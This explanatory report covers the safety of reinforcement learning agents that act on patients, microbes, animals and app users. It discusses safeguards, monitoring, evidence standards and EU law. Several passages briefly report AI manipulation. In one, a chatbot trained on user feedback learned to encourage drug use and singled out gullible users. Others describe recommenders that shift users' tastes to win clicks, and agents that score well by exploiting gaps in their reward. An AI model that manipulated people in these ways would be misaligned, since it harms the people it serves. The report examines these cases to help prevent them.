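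None of these learned schedules has results from patients. The review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) still describes RL as less mature in oncology than other kinds of machine learning, and says its use depends on reliable simulators and clinical validation.

### Microbes in bioreactors

A laboratory vessel of microbes would be a safer place to test such agents. Companies use living cells in bioreactors to make chemicals. Two species can sometimes divide the work, but the faster-growing one tends to crowd out the other.

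In *Deep reinforcement learning for the control of microbial co-cultures in bioreactors*, Treloar, Fedorec and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to keep two or more simulated populations at target levels. The agent could only switch its inputs fully on or off, but when measurements were infrequent it did better than a standard proportional-integral controller, which makes fine adjustments based on the current error and the accumulated past error. Two later studies also used simulated bacteria. In *Reinforcement learning for efficient and robust multi-setpoint and multi-trajectory tracking in bioprocesses* (2025), an agent controlled two strains of *E. coli* with coloured light. In *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025), an agent raised the yield of fatty acids by up to 40%.

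Live tests of learned controllers seem to be rare, though *Host-Aware Control of Gene Expression using Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) cites one on the density of microbes in bioreactors. In the clearest recent live result, *Directing microbial co-culture composition using cybernetic control*, Lee, Morlock and colleagues (2025) used a proportional-integral controller rather than reinforcement learning. They cultured *E. coli* with *Pseudomonas putida*, which grows best at a different temperature. The controller estimated the mix of species from noisy sensor readings and warmed or cooled the vessel to correct it. It held the mix steady for seven days, or about 250 generations.

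The researchers note that the experiment ended before the cells could adapt to escape control. A heat-tolerant strain of *P. putida* would have had an advantage whenever the controller warmed the vessel. As with the cultured rat neurons, the change might have been visible in the log of the controller's actions before it was visible in the mix of bacteria. A run of several months could show whether this happens.

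### Missing mutations and lost drugs

In Weaver and colleagues' simulation, each genotype is one mutation away from four others, so an agent can keep the bacteria at a genotype that none of those four outgrows. The *E. coli* genome has about five million base pairs, each of which could change to three others, so a real genotype has about 15 million such neighbours, before counting larger changes such as genes acquired from other bacteria. Most of these mutations won't help against a given drug, but one that does is enough for the bacteria to escape. The agent would then continue a schedule designed for the bacteria that the mutant has replaced. Adding sites to the simulation helps only if researchers know which sites matter and can measure them.

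Learning directly from patients would avoid some of these errors but cause others. Each of Weaver and colleagues' agents trained on 500 courses of 20 days, or 10,000 daily observations, which would take 27 years to collect from a single patient. Each simulated course also started with the original bacteria, whereas a real patient keeps the bacteria that survived the previous course. A health app that sends prompts at random does little harm if one is badly timed, but an agent that tries an antibiotic at random may select a resistant strain that survives long after the experiment, and the drug may then be useless when the patient needs it.

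Pauses in treatment carry a similar risk in cancer. Gallagher and colleagues point out that leaving a tumour larger gives it more opportunity to mutate and spread. Their equations don't include mutation or spread, so their agent could not learn to avoid them.

Some simulators assume that resistance to a drug rises with use and always declines when doctors stop prescribing it. One is *abx_amr_simulator* (Lee and Blumberg, 2026), which models antibiotic prescribing in a community. Lee and Blumberg plan to add irreversible changes later. Until then, an agent trained in the simulator could learn to use a drug heavily and then pause it, which would be harmful if resistance didn't decline in practice.

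### Other people's infections

Resistant bacteria can spread, so an antibiotic that is best for one patient may harm others. Lee and Blumberg's simulator makes this conflict explicit. Its reward is

R = (1 − λ) · R_individual + λ · R_community,

where R_individual is the average benefit to the patients treated, R_community is higher when resistance is lower, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the user.

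Suppose a powerful antibiotic benefits a patient by 10 points and harms the community by 5 points through added resistance, while a milder one benefits the patient by 8 and harms the community by 1. If the agent's reward function gives weight λ to the community and 1 − λ to the patient, the powerful drug scores 10 − 15λ and the milder one 8 − 9λ, so the agent prescribes the milder drug whenever λ is above one third. Training data cannot determine the right value of λ. Doctors already make this trade-off when they save certain antibiotics for serious infections, and patients can ask them about it. The trade-off is easy to overlook when it is made by a weight inside a reward function.

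Weaver and colleagues' reward covers a single population of bacteria, so it has no term for effects on other patients. An agent could score well by relying on cefotaxime, which the optimal policy used on more than half of the days, even if the same choice in thousands of patients made the drug less useful for all of them.

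## Safeguards: objectives, tests and rules for agents that act on living subjects

The reward for Weaver and colleagues' antibiotic agent did not account for other patients, and a recommender's reward for clicks does not account for the user's earlier tastes. Designers could add the missing term, but for tastes they would have to decide which ones are better and by how much. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) avoid that decision in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by training the agent so that it earns no reward from changing the person or organism it acts on.

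### Objectives that ignore one route to the reward

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. To see whether an agent has an incentive to change something delicate, they draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had already read incentives from such diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to the agent's reward.

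In the example of the news app that shows ten articles a week, two paths lead to the reward:

articles → clicks

articles → taste → clicks

An ordinary agent picks the action a with the highest expected U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward and Z(a) is the user's taste after that action. A path-specific agent maximises U(a, Z(ā)) instead, where ā is a default action such as showing balanced articles. It scores every action as if the user's taste had developed as it would under the default.

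Over 20 weeks, angry articles got 142 clicks and balanced ones got 100, because the share of angry articles the user clicked rose from 40% to 80%. The path-specific agent shows balanced articles because it counts clicks as if the user's taste had not changed, in which case the angry articles would have gotten only 80.

A path-specific agent can still respond to changes it didn't cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 points for reaching it by a short path, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. A path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

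This flexibility depends on the baseline. If the designers reset the baseline to the user's current taste at every decision, the agent could keep showing angry articles after an election that filled the app with them. If they fix it at the user's taste in the first week, the agent ignores changes that users have made for themselves.

A more serious problem is that ignoring a side effect doesn't prevent it. Suppose the user had clicked 55% of angry articles from the start. Those articles would be the better choice even with taste held fixed, and the agent would push the user toward 80% without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew fonder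 of what they saw.

The method is therefore safe only if the subject is hard to harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way, but the experiment in which X's algorithm shifted users' opinions within seven weeks gives reason to doubt it. The penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues proposed at least applies to side effects too.

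The method also needs a causal model. Designers have to decide which variables affect which others, measure the user's taste and estimate how it would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, experiments can't provide the required estimates without further assumptions, because no real user can both experience the agent's action and have their taste develop as if it had never happened. A simulator can calculate what would happen in that case, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

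Habituation needs the opposite treatment, because the agent has to account for its own influence. In the earlier example of a walking app, an agent that ignored its influence on habituation would prompt every day, which was the worst schedule. Designers should therefore block a path if the agent could score better by changing the subject, but keep it if it shows that the agent is making the subject less responsive. Blocking the first kind of path would not suit an agent that trains cattle or mice, since its purpose is to change the animal.

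### Finding out what has changed

Suppose an app decides at random each morning whether to prompt a person to walk, and records whether they do.

| | First month | Sixth month | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks on mornings with a prompt | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Walks on mornings without one | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Effect of a prompt | 20 points | 7 points | −13 points |

Someone who looked only at the mornings with a prompt would see a fall of 15 points. There was also a fall of two points on mornings without a prompt, so colder weather or some other outside change probably explains two of the 15. The other 13 are due to the prompt becoming less effective.

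This calculation assumes that the outside change lowers both rows by the same number of points. If it lowered them by the same proportion instead, bad weather would reduce 60% to 57%, and the weaker effect would account for 12 points. The difference between these assumptions hardly matters here, but it would after a large outside change. If walking fell from 60% to 35% with prompts and from 40% to 20% without, the effect would shrink from 20 points to 15, but prompts would multiply walking by 1.75 instead of 1.5. Researchers should decide whether to measure the effect in points or as a ratio before they see the data.

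The sample also has to be large. With 200 independent mornings in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error on the apparent 13-point weakening is about 14 points, so the weakening could be chance. With 500 mornings in each cell, the margin is about 9 points.

To find out whether the app has made its users less likely to walk unprompted, researchers would still need a separate group that never received prompts.

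Other checks can help to explain why a response has weakened.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the agent, then test again | Recovery suggests habituation or fatigue | No recovery may mean lasting learning, resistance or too short a pause |
| Run the same policy on fresh subjects | A strong response suggests that the old subjects have changed | A weak one may mean bad weather, a faulty device or subjects that learned from others |
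| Freeze the policy | The agent's learning can't explain any further change | Whether the subject or its surroundings changed |

A rested animal may habituate faster than it did the first time, so researchers should repeat the whole series of stimuli after a pause instead of testing once. With bacteria, they can freeze a sample of the original population and thaw it months later, which makes the comparison with fresh subjects nearly exact. Farmers can't do this with cows, so they would have to use new animals that may differ in age or temperament.

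Researchers with enough animals could test the old and new policies on animals that have already lived under the old policy and on animals that haven't. If the new policy does better only on the first group, it has probably adapted to what the old policy did to them, which would make it a poor choice for the next herd.

### Monitoring a live algorithm

An agent that keeps learning can develop faults that no test before launch could have found. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) write in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that researchers can validate such an algorithm only after the trial ends. Until then, they need limits on the algorithm and a way to detect problems. In the Oralytics toothbrushing trial, staff checked every day whether anyone had received too many or too few messages. The team also kept the probability of sending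 a message away from 0 and 1.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report what went wrong. The team had ranked possible problems by severity. Red problems could harm participants or ruin the data. Yellow ones stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising, and triggered an automatic email to the developers. Green ones only needed recording.

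| Fault in Oralytics | Occasions | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm crashed | 2 | Phones used their last stored schedule |
| It lost contact with its own database | 3 | It scheduled each message with a probability of one half |
| App data were missing or unreadable | 2 | The algorithm left the affected data out of its learning |
| Some phones received blank schedules | 1 | Staff noticed, and engineers fixed it the next working day |

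The blank schedules occurred because the software that passed messages to the phones did not wait long enough for the algorithm to finish. The team never detected an unreasonable number of messages.

A more worrying fault occurred in a similar trial of MiWaves, an app that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants but did not update the algorithm. The algorithm's list of participants no longer matched the real one, so it assigned one person's treatment to another. The developers fixed this within a day.

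These systems caught broken software, but their checks would probably have missed a change in the participants. If the messages had stopped affecting brushing in the fifth week, the number of messages sent would still have been reasonable and the database would still have been running. A weekly comparison of brushing with and without a message would have tested for this more directly, but the results would have been noisy. About five people joined every two weeks and each stayed for ten weeks, so only about 25 took part at a time, giving roughly 350 decisions a week.

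A fallback has to suit the action, because an agent can harmlessly send toothbrushing messages at random but can't safely give antibiotics or electric pulses that way. A drug-scheduling agent could fall back on the doctor's standard prescription, and a collar that has lost its satellite signal could stop giving pulses.

### How much evidence before launch

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) proposes six levels of evidence for medical RL. According to the review, most published studies develop policies from old records and never test them on patients. For an agent that schedules cancer drugs, the ladder might look like this.

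| Rung | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulation | Does the problem match what patients need? | Does a lower PSA mean a longer life? |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Did doctors mostly pause treatment in healthier men? |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | How much later does the tumour progress? |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | What if blood tests are wrong or patients miss visits? |
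| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Do patients in a randomised trial do better? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Do new patients respond as the trial's patients did? |

Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. An agent sending low-stakes messages can learn cautiously on real people, while a drug may need strong evidence beforehand. This proposal is sensible, but it comes from one author, and nobody seems to have tested whether using it prevents harm.

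The last rung is a review, rollback or new trial when conditions drift. Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo changes in the subject. If a bad policy has selected for resistant bacteria or taught a herd to ignore a tone, the previous version will now act on a changed infection or herd. A team should therefore retest the old version before relying on it as a safe default.

### Limits, stopping rules and a way out

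Zhao also warns against expressing an absolute medical prohibition as a large negative reward, because an agent can accept the penalty in exchange for enough reward elsewhere. A hard cap prevents that trade. In the walking-app example, a limit of two prompts in any three days would make a short-sighted agent follow the best of the four schedules, even though it has no model of habituation. To set the cap, the designers would have to know roughly how fast people recover, and a cap based on the average would suit some people badly.

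Exploration needs limits too. For drugs, limiting which options the agent may try matters more than giving each option a minimum probability, as in the trials of health prompts. Doctors could approve a short list of drugs for each patient, and the agent could randomise only when the doctors have no good reason to prefer one drug to another.

The team should set a stopping rule in advance and base it on a measure of the subject's welfare, such as an animal's weight, rather than on the agent's reward. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A team that tests each week's data separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks. The team could set a stricter threshold for stopping than for taking a closer look.

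As a further safeguard, people can delete the app, but animals usually can't leave. Geese can fly to another field, but a cow can't take off her collar, and the mice in Yu and colleagues' automated cages got all their water by doing trials. Designers can give animals a partial way out. Nofence's collars stop giving pulses after three rounds if the cow keeps going, and a training cage could provide some water unconditionally. The mice might then learn more slowly, but researchers could see how often they chose to work when they didn't have to.

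### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence on people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text after a July 2026 revision. The first ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second covers exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

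The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* says that the ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. A system may learn to manipulate people because their feedback rewards it, much as Williams and colleagues' simulated users taught a chatbot to encourage drug use. In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot leads users into dangerous exercise without rest or water. The ban can apply even if the company wanted only to keep people healthy, provided it failed to take suitable precautions. The guidelines aren't binding, and authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

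Much of the steering in earlier examples would fall outside the bans. The two-button games cost people a few cents, which is not significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines consider subliminal prompts toward healthy choices unlikely to cause significant harm. They do, however, give reinforcement schedules aimed at children as an example of exploitation.

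The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment picked out users whom the prompt described as gullible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the second ban covers only the listed vulnerabilities, so gullibility alone would not count. The first ban could still apply if the harm was serious enough.

A slow change in taste is harder to judge. Under the guidelines, cumulative and long-lasting effects count toward significant harm, and regulators need only a plausible causal link, not proof that the effect has occurred. But the best evidence for such a link is a comparison with people the system left alone, and usually only the company can create that group. An audit of users' logs alone, like the one George and colleagues proposed, would be weaker evidence.

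### Systems that learn after approval

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires an assessment before launch. It defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider had not planned in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that announces in advance that its agent will keep learning may therefore be able to treat many later policies as planned. The definition also covers only changes to the AI system, so if a user becomes dependent on an agent whose policy is frozen, there has been no substantial modification, even though the agent's effect may be very different.

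The Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting experience from a system's use, which comes closer to what is needed. A useful version would also track how a randomly chosen comparison group responds, in addition to complaints and accidents. But an ordinary recommender or walking app is probably not high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also reports that the obligations for one large class of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

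The Act does not cover systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also, in effect, excludes the interests of animals, since the two bans protect only persons. If a faulty collar injured a herd, the Act's definition of a serious incident might cover the injury as harm to property.

### Collars and ethical review

Whether farmers may use virtual fences depends on national law. Hall Hansson reports that Sweden, which had banned them over animal welfare concerns, has allowed them since January 2026. Farmers also use them in Norway, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, while some other countries still ban them. Rules for pets can differ from those for livestock. Wales, for example, banned electric shock collars for cats and dogs in 2010.

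Permission to use a device does little to restrict the software inside it. In a simulation by James and colleagues, an adaptive program made pulses more likely when a herd received very few. A company could add a rule like that to collars already on animals through a software update. Instead of relying on device approval, regulators could limit the number and strength of pulses per animal per day, and require companies to report both after each update.

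Ethical review covers experiments more closely than commercial use. Under the EU's Directive 2010/63, researchers need authorisation for experiments that may harm live vertebrates, such as fish and mice, or cephalopods, such as octopuses. The directive doesn't cover nematode worms or cockroaches. It also excludes ordinary farming, so a farmer can put collars on a thousand cattle without the approval a university might need to test the same collars.

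Trials on people usually go to an institutional review board, which weighs the risks before the trial begins. A company that tests a new feed on its own users often faces no such review. A board can't inspect the policy that an agent will have learned by the third month, but it can approve limits on the agent, such as the maximum number of prompts, the permitted probabilities and the rule for stopping. Trella and colleagues note that when an action could have side effects, as a drug can, designers restrict the agent's choices according to the participant's current condition.

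### How much freedom to give the agent

The case for autonomy is strongest where a subject changes faster than people can respond. The cultured neurons in Wülfing and colleagues' experiment drifted over tens of minutes for up to 17 hours, so a person would have had to keep adjusting the stimulation throughout. A collar can stop its tone as soon as a cow turns, which a farmer with a remote control could not do for a hundred animals. A collar that adapts to each animal could also spare quick learners unnecessary pulses.

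Autonomy may also improve health. The men in the adaptive therapy trial received much less of their drug than they would have under continuous treatment, and a system that detects illness early may let a vet treat a pig sooner. Safeguards that delay such systems can therefore also cause harm. Requiring a nurse to approve every toothbrushing message would make the app too expensive to run and would prevent very little harm.

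The case for restraint is strongest where an action is hard to undo. In MiWaves, a day of mixed-up assignments gave some people the wrong prompts, whereas the same error with chemotherapy could kill someone. Rolling out updates quickly also spreads mistakes, because a bad update can reach every collar before anyone sees how the cattle respond.

Asking a person to approve each decision is only a partial safeguard. Zhao notes that people can rely too much on automated advice or grow tired of alerts, and recommends recording how doctors override the system. If a doctor approves every recommendation, the recommendations may all be good, or the doctor may have stopped checking them. A hospital could find out which by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong recommendation, with a second person ready to stop it before it reaches the patient.
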